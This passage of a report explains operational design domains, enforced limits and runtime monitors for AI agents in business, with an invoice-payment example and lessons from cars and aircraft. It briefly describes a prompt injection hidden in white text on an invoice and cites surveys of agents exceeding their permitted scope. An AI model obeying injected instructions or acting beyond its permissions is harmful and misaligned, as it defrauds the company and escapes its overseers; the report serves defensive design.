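# Operational design domains and runtime monitoring for AI agents in business systems

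## What operational design domains, limits and runtime monitors are

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which engineers designed an automated system to work. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include road type, weather and time of day. It is now spreading to software agents, in which a language model completes a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions in other software. Companies use these agents to pay invoices, change customer records and deploy code. An agent's ODD is a written statement of which invoices, records or deployments the agent should handle, and under what circumstances.

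A written operational design domain does not by itself keep an agent within it, so it needs limits and runtime monitors. Limits are restrictions that software or infrastructure enforces regardless of the model's output. Runtime monitors observe the agent while it works and check whether a stated property holds.

### How a business agent works

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money on its own. An ordinary program called the harness passes information to the model and carries out its requests. Each request to other software is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as an amount and an account number.

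The agent works in a loop. The harness sends the model a block of text containing the task, the company's instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a proposed tool call. The harness executes the call in the real system, adds the result to the text and sends the whole text back to the model, which proposes the next call. The loop ends when the model replies with a closing message instead of a call, or when the harness stops it, for instance after a fixed number of rounds.

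An invoice agent at an invented company pays euro invoices of up to €5,000 that match a purchase order within 2%, provided the supplier is on the approved list and its bank details have not changed for 30 days. Everything else goes to a clerk. An invoice for €1,840 arrives from a paper merchant. The model proposes a call to read it, which returns the amount, the merchant's name, a bank account and a purchase order number. The model then proposes fetching the purchase order, which is for €1,820, so the invoice is about 1.1% over. A third call fetches the supplier's record, which shows that the merchant is approved and that its bank account matches the one on the invoice and has not changed in fourteen months. The model then proposes a payment, with the amount, the account and the invoice number as arguments. The harness passes the request to the payment service, which returns a confirmation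 number. The model writes a one-line closing note and the cycle ends. The trace is the time-ordered record of these four calls, with their arguments and results.

The payment is only a line of text until the harness executes the last call. The natural place for a check is between the model's proposal and that execution, but the simplest harnesses have no check there and run any well-formed call the model produces.

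### How much agents may already change

Only one of the four calls changed anything outside the agent. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) makes the same distinction, sorting 177,436 publicly available agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something in the outside world. Action tools rose from 27% of total use, measured by downloads, in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools after download, and software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so the figures are better evidence of the direction developers are taking than of what an accounts department permits.

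The evidence on what permissions firms give AI agents comes from surveys. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals early in the year. Of these, 53% said their AI tools or agents could write to cloud productivity and collaboration suites, 40% to email, 27% to customer data platforms, 25% to code repositories and 13% to cloud infrastructure. For 8%, they could write to identity providers, the systems that create accounts and grant privileges, where a wrong action can widen the agent's own access. Only 29% limited their AI tools to read-only access.

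Netskope, which sells AI security products, sponsored the survey behind these numbers, and the question covered "AI tools/agents" together. In the same survey, 33% of respondents had agents in acknowledged production use and a further 23% reported deployments unknown to the IT department. Together these fall well short of the 71% with some write access, so part of that access must belong to simpler assistants or to agents still in trials. A smaller survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found wider use. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that only 15% of that survey's 228 respondents in January 2026 said they had no agents in production. The two surveys probably used different definitions of an agent.

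Fewer organisations let agents handle money, as the invoice agent does, than let them use email or documents, but the practice is not rare. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a consultancy's survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 21% said that agents in their organisations could initiate financial transactions and 19% said that agents could sign and execute contracts.

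### The domain, the conditions met and the actions permitted

The standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, the driving automation vocabulary published by the engineering body SAE International. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, reproduces the definition from the June 2018 edition of J3016. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". A note adds that these conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, a car industry standards association, gives the example of a motorway system whose domain is limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry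 conditions.

Operating conditions are mostly physical on a motorway, but in a company they are mostly rules and records. *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Romanova, 2024), an early proposal to apply the ODD to systems that manage corporations, describes the surroundings of such a system as largely laws and internal regulations. It suggests that companies write their policies in two versions, one for people and one for machines. The proposal concerns boards of directors and reports no trial of the idea, but the observation about surroundings also applies to more routine work. For example, whether the paper merchant counts as "approved" depends on a list that somebody in purchasing maintains.

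In everyday talk, an agent's "scope" can mean three things that are useful to separate. The ODD describes the conditions the agent was designed for. The conditions it actually meets at a given time may differ from these. The third is the set of actions the company permits the agent to take within the ODD.

Suppose the next invoice is in Swiss francs. The actual conditions no longer satisfy the ODD, and the moment this happens is called a domain exit. The agent's access to the payment service still works, and the model may continue as it did with euro invoices. Suppose instead that a euro invoice arrives with a digit missing from the account number, and the model proposes to change the supplier's record to match. The invoice is within the ODD, but the agent is not permitted to edit supplier records. A company that has written down only conditions, or only permissions, will miss one of these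 two cases.

Actual conditions can also move outside the domain without any sign in the data. If purchasing removes a supplier from the approved list in the morning and the database updates overnight, the agent will spend the day reading a record that still lists the supplier as approved. According to the University of York's guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the makers of an automated vehicle must show that it operates safely within the defined conditions, and also that it detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state.

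### Instructions, limits and monitors

Under the ODD, an invoice for €7,400 should go to the clerk. A company can try to ensure this in several ways, some much stronger than others.

The easiest is an instruction in the text that the harness sends to the model, for example that any invoice above €5,000 goes to a clerk. The model will usually comply, but nothing compels it to, because the instruction is only one of many pieces of text that influence what it proposes. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems fail, describes several ways in which such instructions can stop working. Many harnesses drop the oldest material when the running record grows too long, and early instructions can go with it. Even when nothing has been dropped, models tend to make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. Results that come back from tools can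 also contain instructions. A fraudster might, for example, print on the invoice, in white letters on a white background, that the finance director has already approved it. The survey does not measure how often these problems occur in business use, so each company would have to find out for itself how often an instruction fails.

A limit works differently. The company configures the payment service so that the agent's credential cannot release more than €5,000 in one transfer. If the model proposes €7,400, the service returns an error every time. Limits are useful because they do not depend on the model's reliability, but they can only check what software can check at that point. A forged invoice for €4,900 would still pass. Lowering the limit to €1,000 would make the service refuse the paper merchant's valid invoice. This is called a false block, the refusal of an action that was permitted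 and correct.

A monitor observes what an agent does and checks it against a rule. A monitor for the invoice agent might read the trace to check that the model looks up the supplier's record before every payment, and report when it skips that step. If the monitor only writes to a log or sends an email, it doesn't stop the payment, and the money may be gone by the time anyone reads the message. The harness can also hold each payment until the monitor has checked it. The two together then act as a limit, and every error by the monitor causes a payment to be wrongly stopped or wrongly released.

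Most firms seem to lean on the weaker arrangements. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey 39% reported logging and after-the-fact monitoring only, against 32% with checks at runtime. Cybersecurity Insiders asked whether organisations could prevent a risky action by an agent before it completed: 9% could, 24% could for some actions, 35% would find it only in the logs and 32% had no view of agent actions at all. (The report's summary turns this into 91% who discover what an agent did only afterwards. Its own breakdown supports 67%, since the 24% can stop some actions in advance.)

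Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports on a survey by Delinea, which sells access controls. In the survey, 99.7% of IT and security leaders had a formal policy on the data that AI tools and agents could reach, but fewer than one in five had detected the latest breach of an agent's intended scope as it happened.

Companies do not block every action they forbid, and agents do take some of those actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), a study commissioned by the security vendor Zenity, reports that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their intended permissions. A later survey by the research firm EMA put the share at 65%, according to Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026). Both figures are shares of organisations,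 not rates per agent or per action. When an agent exceeds its intended permissions, no working limit stopped it at that point, almost by definition.

### Why a test before release is not enough

Some firms place a lot of confidence in pre-release testing and come close to relying on it instead of operating limits and runtime monitors. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August VentureBeat survey of enterprises. Of the respondents with autonomous agents, 56% either let certain changes go live on automated evaluation results alone, without human review, or were building towards that within a year. The figure combines current practice with plans. It was 75% in July, and a different mix of respondents may explain part of the drop.

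Conventional software is largely deterministic, as Wang and colleagues note, while agents rely on probabilistic models. Given the same invoice twice, an agent may check the supplier's record before paying on one run and skip that check on the next. If both payments are correct, a test that looks only at outcomes scores the runs the same, although the second run would have missed a changed bank account. A short trial can also miss rare errors. If the agent pays wrongly once in every 1,000 invoices on average, a trial of 300 invoices has about a 74% chance of showing no errors. At 200 invoices a day, the company can then expect a wrong payment about every five working days.

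The conditions an agent works under can also change after testing. The model's provider may replace it with a newer version. Someone may change a tool's settings, which Wang and colleagues list among the causes of failed, unintended or unsafe actions. New suppliers may send invoices in layouts that no test included.

Credentials also change, and less visibly. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports, based on data the vendor Nudge Security gathered from its customers' systems, that agents often run on the access of the employee who set them up and may keep it when that employee changes roles. The access grants last until someone revokes them. An invoice agent that passed its test in March on a junior accountant's login could by November be the only thing still using that login. A €5,000 ceiling in the payment service would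 still apply to the agent, but the March test result would no longer describe the conditions it runs in.

This report begins with vehicles and aircraft, whose makers have worked with such boundaries the longest. It then explains how to write a domain for a business agent, build limits into its credentials and tools, check each action before it runs, and watch sequences of actions and slow changes for signs that the agent is leaving its domain. Later sections cover approval, handover and stopping, followed by testing the whole system and approving it again when something changes. The last sections cover legal requirements and the strength of the evidence.

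## How vehicles and aircraft are held to their limits

An engineer writing the ODD of a car must first decide which conditions to mention, and two standards list conditions to consider. Khastgir (2020) set out the British one, PAS 1883, in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*. It contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503, published as *Road Vehicles* (ISO, 2023). BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the international standard, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), and withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025.

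### Writing the conditions down

Both standards sort conditions into the same three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as road types, lanes, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions cover weather, fog and dust, light, and the radio and satellite links a vehicle may depend on. They include falling snow, though ice on the road counts as scenery. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

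A short ODD for an invented motorway system, using attributes and several values from the British standard, might look like this:

| Group | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorways with at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 m wide; asphalt or concrete | All other roads; roadworks; icy or flooded surfaces |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight; rain up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute | Snowfall; visibility below 500 m in fog or smoke |
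| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries and motorcycles; own speed up to 70 mph | Pedestrians, cyclists and animals |
| Across groups | Own speed up to 40 mph in any rain | Own speed above 40 mph in any rain |

Khastgir requires the writer to state the time and area over which a rainfall figure is averaged, because rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, and the rain falling on the car may be much heavier than the average. Verbal labels are too coarse for some systems. "Heavy rain" in the British standard covers 7.6 to 50 mm/h, so the limit for a car that copes with 10 mm/h but fails at 40 mm/h must be given as a number.

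Even an ODD with numerical limits can change when someone rewrites it. Khastgir gives the ODD of a trial vehicle at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London twice, as a table and as text. The table permits standing water and lying snow only at small depths, while the text permits both without mentioning depth.

### The domain as a set of combinations

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, turns such lists into mathematics. Each attribute has a set of possible values, and the operational domain (OD) contains every combination of them:

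OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Here D₁ is the set of values for the first attribute, D₂ the set for the second, and so on. If the attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and whether pedestrians are present (yes or no), the operational domain has six members. The ODD is the subset that satisfies a specification, which is a list of statements joined by "and". If the specification permits only motorways without pedestrians, the ODD has one member, (motorway, no).

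The current operational domain is the combination of conditions the vehicle is in now. Monitoring the ODD means testing whether that combination is within the ODD. A sensor error can make the test return "inside" when the vehicle is outside.

ISO adds the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions where the vehicle will have to work. Some of these conditions often fall outside the ODD. For example, a car built for dry weather may have to work in a city where it rains, so its designers need a plan for rain.

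The set notation also shows why a separate limit on each attribute is not enough. Both standards use the example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 on a dry road but only 40 in the rain (miles per hour in the British text, kilometres per hour in the international one). Suppose an engineer writes this as two limits, a maximum speed of 70 mph and a maximum rainfall of 7.6 mm/h. A car doing 70 mph in the rain satisfies both. With separate limits, the engineer can exclude this combination only by also prohibiting 70 mph on dry roads or by prohibiting all driving in rain.

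The remedy is one statement that covers both attributes: not (rain and speed above 40 mph). Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, although the paper's grammar already has the "not" and "and" needed to write this one. Tables tend to omit such statements. In Khastgir's sample, the checklist permits motorways, but the matching text forbids them in rainfall.

Systems other than road vehicles have the same problem. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) defines the ODD of any computing system as a set of working points, each pairing a level of usefulness with a context. Its example is a network of battery-powered sensors that can carry 30 packets of data a second when radio interference is between 0 and −10 dB, but only 10 a second at −30 dB, the worst interference. Separate limits of 30 packets a second and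 −30 dB would allow both at once, which the network cannot deliver.

Conditions that nobody thought of cause a different problem. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification that does not mention smoke allows any amount of it. ISO has a similar rule for zones, where naming a zone includes everything inside it unless the writer excludes something. This convention keeps an ODD short enough to read, but it also permits any condition the writer overlooked.

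A set also doesn't show how often each combination of conditions occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while a tester with the proportions reversed measures 86%. Two testers could likewise measure different success rates for a car that drives better in clear weather than in drizzle, even if its ODD permits both. A single success rate for the whole domain therefore means little without the mix of conditions in which it was measured.

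### Leaving the domain on the road

Detecting domain exit only as it happens usually leaves a car too little time to respond. ISO therefore describes monitoring as forecasting an approaching boundary early enough for the car to act. The car can switch to a degraded mode, for instance by slowing down, or issue a transition demand, which is a request for a person to take over. It can also carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in the minimal risk condition. Khastgir, adapting the SAE vocabulary, defines that condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue.

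The choice depends partly on the level of automation, which SAE grades from 0 to 5. At level 2 the driver supervises the whole time and is the fallback. At level 3 the driver may attend to something else but must respond to a transition demand. A level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition without human help.

A level 3 car must issue a takeover demand well before it reaches the limit of its ODD. If it is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a fog bank outside its ODD and gives the driver ten seconds to respond, it covers 300 m in that time. If the driver does not respond, braking gently to a stop at 3 m/s² takes another 150 m (30² ÷ (2 × 3)). The car must therefore issue the demand at least 450 m before the fog. A car whose sensors first recognise fog at 200 m cannot give the driver ten seconds and still stop before reaching it.

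Stopping for every brief change would also be a mistake, because another vehicle can run into a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. ISO lets a manufacturer include time limits in the boundary, for example by permitting up to two minutes of heavy rain. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, interviewed 13 people, most of them at car makers and their suppliers, before the international standard appeared. A majority wanted something similar, a description of a further region beyond the ODD in which the system performs worse but is still safe. All 13 mentioned the lack of a standard format for an ODD.

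### Tesla's Autopilot outside its intended conditions

A simpler protection at level 2, which Khastgir advises, is to prevent drivers from activating the feature when the ODD conditions do not hold. Tesla's level 2 system, Autopilot, combines cruise control that responds to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's manuals describe Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, where traffic joins and leaves by slip roads, but drivers could also engage it elsewhere.

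In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, responded in 2017 by recommending that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A very similar fatal crash followed at Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019.

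The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles vehicle recalls. It opened an evaluation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis. The investigators reviewed 956 crashes. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that they excluded more than half because the data were insufficient, Autopilot was off, another party was at fault or the crash was not relevant. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla struck something. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reports 13 fatal crashes.

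These figures count crashes without adjusting for miles driven, but the regulator's criticism was about Autopilot's design, which gave drivers a great deal of freedom and did little to keep them attentive. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the agency's finding of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

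In December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering every model with any version of Autopilot, about two million vehicles. NHTSA reports that the company accepted in the filing that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened* quotes the remedy, a software update that added checks on the driver's attention, including when the driver uses Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approaches traffic controls. The update also suspends drivers who repeatedly fail these checks. Autosteer still worked outside those highways, but under closer supervision. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 based on the recall and at the same time opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the remedy works.

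NHTSA has since turned to a related failure in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more ambitious system, which also requires a driver to watch the road. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes how the system failed to detect that it was in a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. The agency moved the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that the case is based on nine crashes and could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla has told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

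Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, the Associated Press notes. This is probably a weakness, because fog that hides the road also spoils the images the software must use to detect the fog. A separate instrument, such as a lidar or a visibility sensor, would be less likely to fail at the same time for the same reason.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

A driver supervising Autopilot is both the monitor and the fallback, and people tend to do both jobs badly when nothing happens for a long time. Aviation engineers use a method called runtime assurance, which gives these jobs to simple software. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running machine without endangering it. Sha later argued for the approach more generally in *Using Simplicity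 to Control Complexity* (2001).

The same cycle repeats many times a second. Sensors report the aircraft's position, speed and attitude, and the main controller proposes a command. This controller may be a neural network or anything else too complicated to verify, so safety does not depend on it. A monitor works out whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying out the command. If so, a switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the switch gives control to a much simpler backup controller, which performs a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, such as levelling the wings and climbing. The main controller regains control once the aircraft has a comfortable safety margin again. Engineers usually require a larger safety margin for returning control than for taking it away, because the switch might otherwise flip back and forth.

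This design has economic as well as technical advantages. Engineers need strong evidence for the monitor, the switch, the backup and the hardware they run on, but they can keep all of these small. The main controller can be as complex as they like, and they can replace it without verifying the rest again, provided the replacement does not change how the aircraft flies.

ASTM International, a standards body, published a practice of this kind, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems generally in 2021. F3269 calls the untrusted part the complex function and the backup a recovery control function. It also includes an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses them, because even a well-written monitor can make the wrong decision if it is given a false altitude.

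### Switching while recovery is still possible

A monitor that acts only once the aircraft is unsafe acts too late. Let S be the set of safe states, here those in which the aircraft has not hit the ground. Let R be the smaller set of recoverable states within S, from which the backup controller can keep the aircraft in S from then on. An aircraft diving steeply 100 m above a hillside is still in S but has already left R.

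The switching rule therefore has to use R. A monitor that runs every Δ seconds may leave the main controller in charge only if every state the aircraft could reach in the next Δ seconds lies in R. When a check fails, the aircraft is still in R because the previous check passed, so the backup can still save it. This holds whatever the main controller does, as long as the engineers have worked out R correctly and the aircraft starts inside it.

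The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter applies the idea with the pilot in the untrusted role. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it for pilots who lose consciousness under high acceleration or lose track of the ground. The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

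A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. Suppose an aircraft at 250 m/s pulls up at 5 g (five times the acceleration of gravity). Gravity offsets about 1 g of that, which leaves roughly 4 g, or 39 m/s², to bend the path, so the aircraft follows a curve with a radius of about 250² ÷ 39, or 1,600 m. Coming out of a 30° dive, it loses about 210 m before it is level. If rolling upright takes one second, it loses another 125 m, for a total of 335 m. From a 60° dive, the total is just over 1,000 m. At 600 m above the ground, the pilot in the 30° dive has height to spare, but the pilot in the 60° dive is already too low for this manoeuvre. A minimum altitude could not separate the two cases, so the monitor has to combine height, speed and angle, as the car had to combine speed and rain.

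The system waits until almost the last moment at which its manoeuvre would still work, because its designers ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above avoiding the collision. Pulling up earlier would be safer on paper, but fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and an unwanted pull-up in the middle of a manoeuvre is a false block with dangers of its own. A system that interfered often would probably have been switched off.

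The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16s in 2014. In May 2016, a trainee over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his aircraft dived towards the desert while his instructor radioed him to recover. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive. By 2019, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least seven pilots. These cases are strong evidence that the method works in service, since several of the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without it. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent and the unnecessary pull-ups.

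### What the methods assume

These methods all depend on conditions that instruments can measure, a safe fallback manoeuvre and a good model of how the machine moves. Business software may lack any of these.

Even on the road, conditions are hard to measure. The wind scale in the British standard refers to readings taken 10 m above open, flat ground, which don't describe the wind a car meets on a bridge. Some vehicles also get data about their surroundings from sensors outside the car. Khastgir points out that safe operation then depends on the quality and delay of those data, since a correct reading that arrives late no longer describes the car's surroundings.

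The fallback manoeuvre is itself safe only under certain conditions. An aircraft approaching a mountain should pull up, but pulling up may be wrong if another aircraft is directly above. A car should not make its fallback stop on a level crossing. Engineers have to check that the manoeuvre works everywhere the system might use it, including some places outside the ODD, because the vehicle will already be there if detection is late.

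The model matters because the edge of R is calculated from it. The car approaching the fog needed 150 m to stop when decelerating at 3 m/s². On a slippery surface that allows only 1.5 m/s², it needs 300 m, and a monitor still using the first figure would act 150 m too late. Learned components make such edges harder to find, and Weyns and Andersson observe that designers may be unable to precisely determine the ODD of a system with such components in advance. Engineers add a safety margin to allow for what they don't know. A wider margin covers more of the model's errors but also causes more unnecessary stops and pull-ups.

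## Writing the operational design domain of a business agent

A car maker can take the attributes of an ODD from a published standard, but a company that puts an agent into its accounts department has no equivalent. It has to decide for itself which conditions matter, with only a few proposals to draw on.

### From vehicles to general AI systems

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed using the ODD for AI systems in general, including models with no fixed purpose. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper with a cover date of 7 March 2023, though a copy on a preprint server dates from June 2026. A week after the cover date, the firm announced in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) that it had started a practice for assessing AI risks.

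Khlaaf objects that most audits of AI systems examine general properties without considering where the system will operate. Risk combines the probability of a hazard with its severity, and both depend on how the system is used, so a buyer can't judge from an error rate alone whether a model is fit for a job. Suppose a model misreads one figure in 1,000. If it drafts meeting notes, somebody may have to correct a number. If it pays invoices, the same error can send out the wrong amount, unless a separate check against the purchase order catches it.

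Khlaaf calls evaluating the risk of a general-purpose model intractable because the model has so many possible uses. Khlaaf instead proposes assessing risk separately for each intended use, just as aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than vehicles in general. Trail of Bits' *ToB NTIA Comments*, a submission to a US government agency, argues that without legal standards, accountability practices have an effect only insofar as they assess claims that somebody has already specified.

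Khlaaf sorts the attributes of an AI system's domain into five categories:

- Application: the field of use, such as finance or health.
- Users and agents: everyone involved, from customers to the workers who label training data.
- Vector: the part of the system through which harm can enter or spread, such as the input data, the model or an interface.
- Protected characteristics: age, disability and so on.
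- Assets: what the organisation could lose, including data and money.

These categories are better for finding hazards than for deciding whether a particular invoice is inside the domain, since an entry such as "finance" does not exclude invoices in Swiss francs. An assessor who works through the vectors will soon see that a stranger can write the invoice file. The users category also separates the roles a person in the loop may have, such as correcting the system or being accountable for it, and a company should know which of these it expects of the clerk. Khlaaf does not test the categories in this position paper and leaves estimating probabilities to others.

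### A claim about one deployment

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) narrows the question to a single deployment. It proposes a document called a Profile, which records a firm's claims about an agent and the evidence for them. MLCommons, a non-profit known for its AI benchmarks, circulated the working draft for comment in September 2026. The lead author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in the field.

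A Profile begins with the scope of the claim:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

D is the deployment, meaning a particular model version with its harness, tools, credentials, surroundings and responsible owner. Two banks that buy the same agent therefore have two deployments and need two Profiles. Each of the other symbols stands for a claim that a test could disprove.

| Symbol | Meaning | What would disprove the claim |
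|---|---|---|
| T | Autonomy tier, a grade of how much the agent does without a person | Logs show people approving by reflex, where the tier relies on their approval |
| O | The operational design domain | The agent carries on after leaving the domain |
| A⁺, A⁻ | Permitted and prohibited action classes, such as reading records or moving money | The agent's access rights cover a class outside A⁺ |
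| C | Control envelope, the safeguards around the agent, such as restricted credentials and logs | A documented safeguard is missing from the running system |

Vehicles need less than this because they do little except carry people and goods. Hsu and colleagues argue that agents can take a far wider range of actions, so conditions alone cannot define the claim. Any class missing from A⁺ is already outside the claim, but writing a prohibited set requires the writer to decide explicitly about the dangerous classes and lets a reader see that nobody forgot them.

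*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an alternative "operational envelope", which also contains permitted actions and a domain, but adds regulatory rules and safety properties that must hold in every run. The safety properties are useful because S(D) has no separate symbol for a requirement like "Never pay the same invoice twice", which is neither a condition of the surroundings nor a class of action. However, the envelope's domain consists of the subject areas in which the agent may reason, while the invoice agent's domain depends mostly on the state of particular records.

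In the MLCommons draft, the ODD consists of the use case, the data, the operational scope, the customers served, the jurisdiction and the cost of failure. The draft's glossary omits operational scope and jurisdiction and adds the set of tools. This difference matters when a company gives an agent a new tool, because that changes the ODD under the glossary's definition. The cost of failure fits poorly in the ODD, because an invoice, for example, cannot be inside or outside it. It is more useful for deciding how strict the other conditions should be.

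Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate use cases in finance, from mortgage origination to margin calls. The list does not include paying supplier invoices, but it does include similar tasks, such as procurement review and the repair of failed payments. Hsu and colleagues expect the list to grow, and they propose to standardise only the form of an ODD and let each institution write its own.

### The alert-triage example

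The draft uses the example of an agent that helps a bank investigate possible money laundering. Monitoring software raises an alert about a retail customer. The agent reads the case and the customer's transactions, looks up the bank's guidance, drafts an explanation and recommends an outcome, which an analyst must approve. The agent is not allowed to close the case, file a report with the authorities, contact the customer or freeze the account.

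The ODD covers retail alerts for structuring, in which somebody splits a sum into smaller transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, and for the rapid movement of funds. It also lists what the agent works from: the case-management system, transaction histories, customer profiles, screening data, guidance on each pattern and the bank's standard for filing reports. Terrorist financing, sanctions evasion, trade-based laundering, complex shell companies and other jurisdictions are out of scope. The claim expires after a month, or sooner if the bank materially changes the model, the tools, the safeguards or the patterns covered.

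The example specifies the subject clearly but not how to establish that an alert belongs to it. An alert that the monitoring software labels as structuring may turn out to involve sanctions evasion, and this may become apparent only after the agent has read the transactions. Such a case is inside the domain if membership depends on the label, but was outside it from the start if membership depends on the facts. The bank needs to name the field that determines whether an alert is in the domain and specify what the agent does when later evidence contradicts that field.

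### Five dimensions and a fixed verdict

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) is a position paper that approaches the problem from robotics and contains no experiments. Its running example is a care robot directed by a language model. A caregiver asks the robot to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring them water if they need it.

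The robot's ODD has five dimensions. The physical dimension covers the building's layout and any obstacles, and the perceptual dimension covers which sensors work and what they can detect. The contextual dimension includes the time of day, how many people are about and which areas are closed. These three follow the vehicle standards. Bensalem and colleagues add a governance dimension, which covers who may authorise what and where policies apply, and a social dimension, which includes privacy and restricted roles. They add these two because an agent works inside an institution, which may forbid things the robot can physically do. When a clinical procedure closes Room 15, the system blocks the robot's visit. The corridor to Room 12 is poorly lit but stays within the domain if the robot keeps to a lower speed.

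Hsu and colleagues mostly describe the agent's job, while the five dimensions mostly describe the conditions when the agent is about to act. An invoice agent's use case and jurisdiction stay the same all year, but its connection to the supplier database can fail at any minute. The perceptual dimension, which covers failed data connections and out-of-date records, is therefore the most useful one for a business agent. The approved-supplier list belongs to the governance dimension. The physical dimension matters little in an accounts department.

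Bensalem and colleagues also want the check for domain membership to be deterministic, so that the same description of the world always produces the same answer and an auditor can reproduce it. The system handles uncertainty before this check, for example by choosing wider safety margins.

A language model is a poor choice for making this decision. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which leading models, working without a separate domain check, missed about 12% of requests outside their assigned subject. The share rose to about 71% when the testers altered the requests to mislead the models. The tests used off-topic requests rather than supplier records, so the figures do not predict an invoice agent's error rate. They are still a good reason to have an ordinary program compare fields when the data has them.

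### Replacing "normal supplier invoice"

A finance manager might describe the agent's job as paying normal supplier invoices, but "normal" is too vague to serve as a condition. Two clerks could disagree about whether it covers a December bill that is twice the usual size, or a regular supplier's first invoice in a new layout. No database has a field for "normal", so the model would have to judge. Its judgement could differ from one run to the next, and would rest partly on text that the supplier wrote.

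To write the conditions, a team can ask the clerks what they look for and find a record to check for each answer. A condition is ready when two people with the same records must reach the same conclusion. "We know this supplier" becomes a status in purchasing's list. "The money is going to the usual account" becomes 30 days without a change to the bank details. "We ordered it, and the price is about right" becomes a match with a purchase order within 2%. "It isn't a big payment" becomes a limit of €5,000.

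Some of the clerks' criteria will be hard to write as fixed conditions. For example, a clerk would question a bill for "strategic advice" from a paper merchant even if it matched an order. The company could add product codes and compare them, or it could ask the model to flag descriptions that seem odd. If it uses the model, a flag should only be able to send an invoice to the clerk, never bring one into the domain. A cleverly worded invoice can then at worst avoid a flag, and it must still meet the fixed conditions. The clerk will receive some perfectly good invoices as a result of the flags.

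### The invoice agent's domain in full

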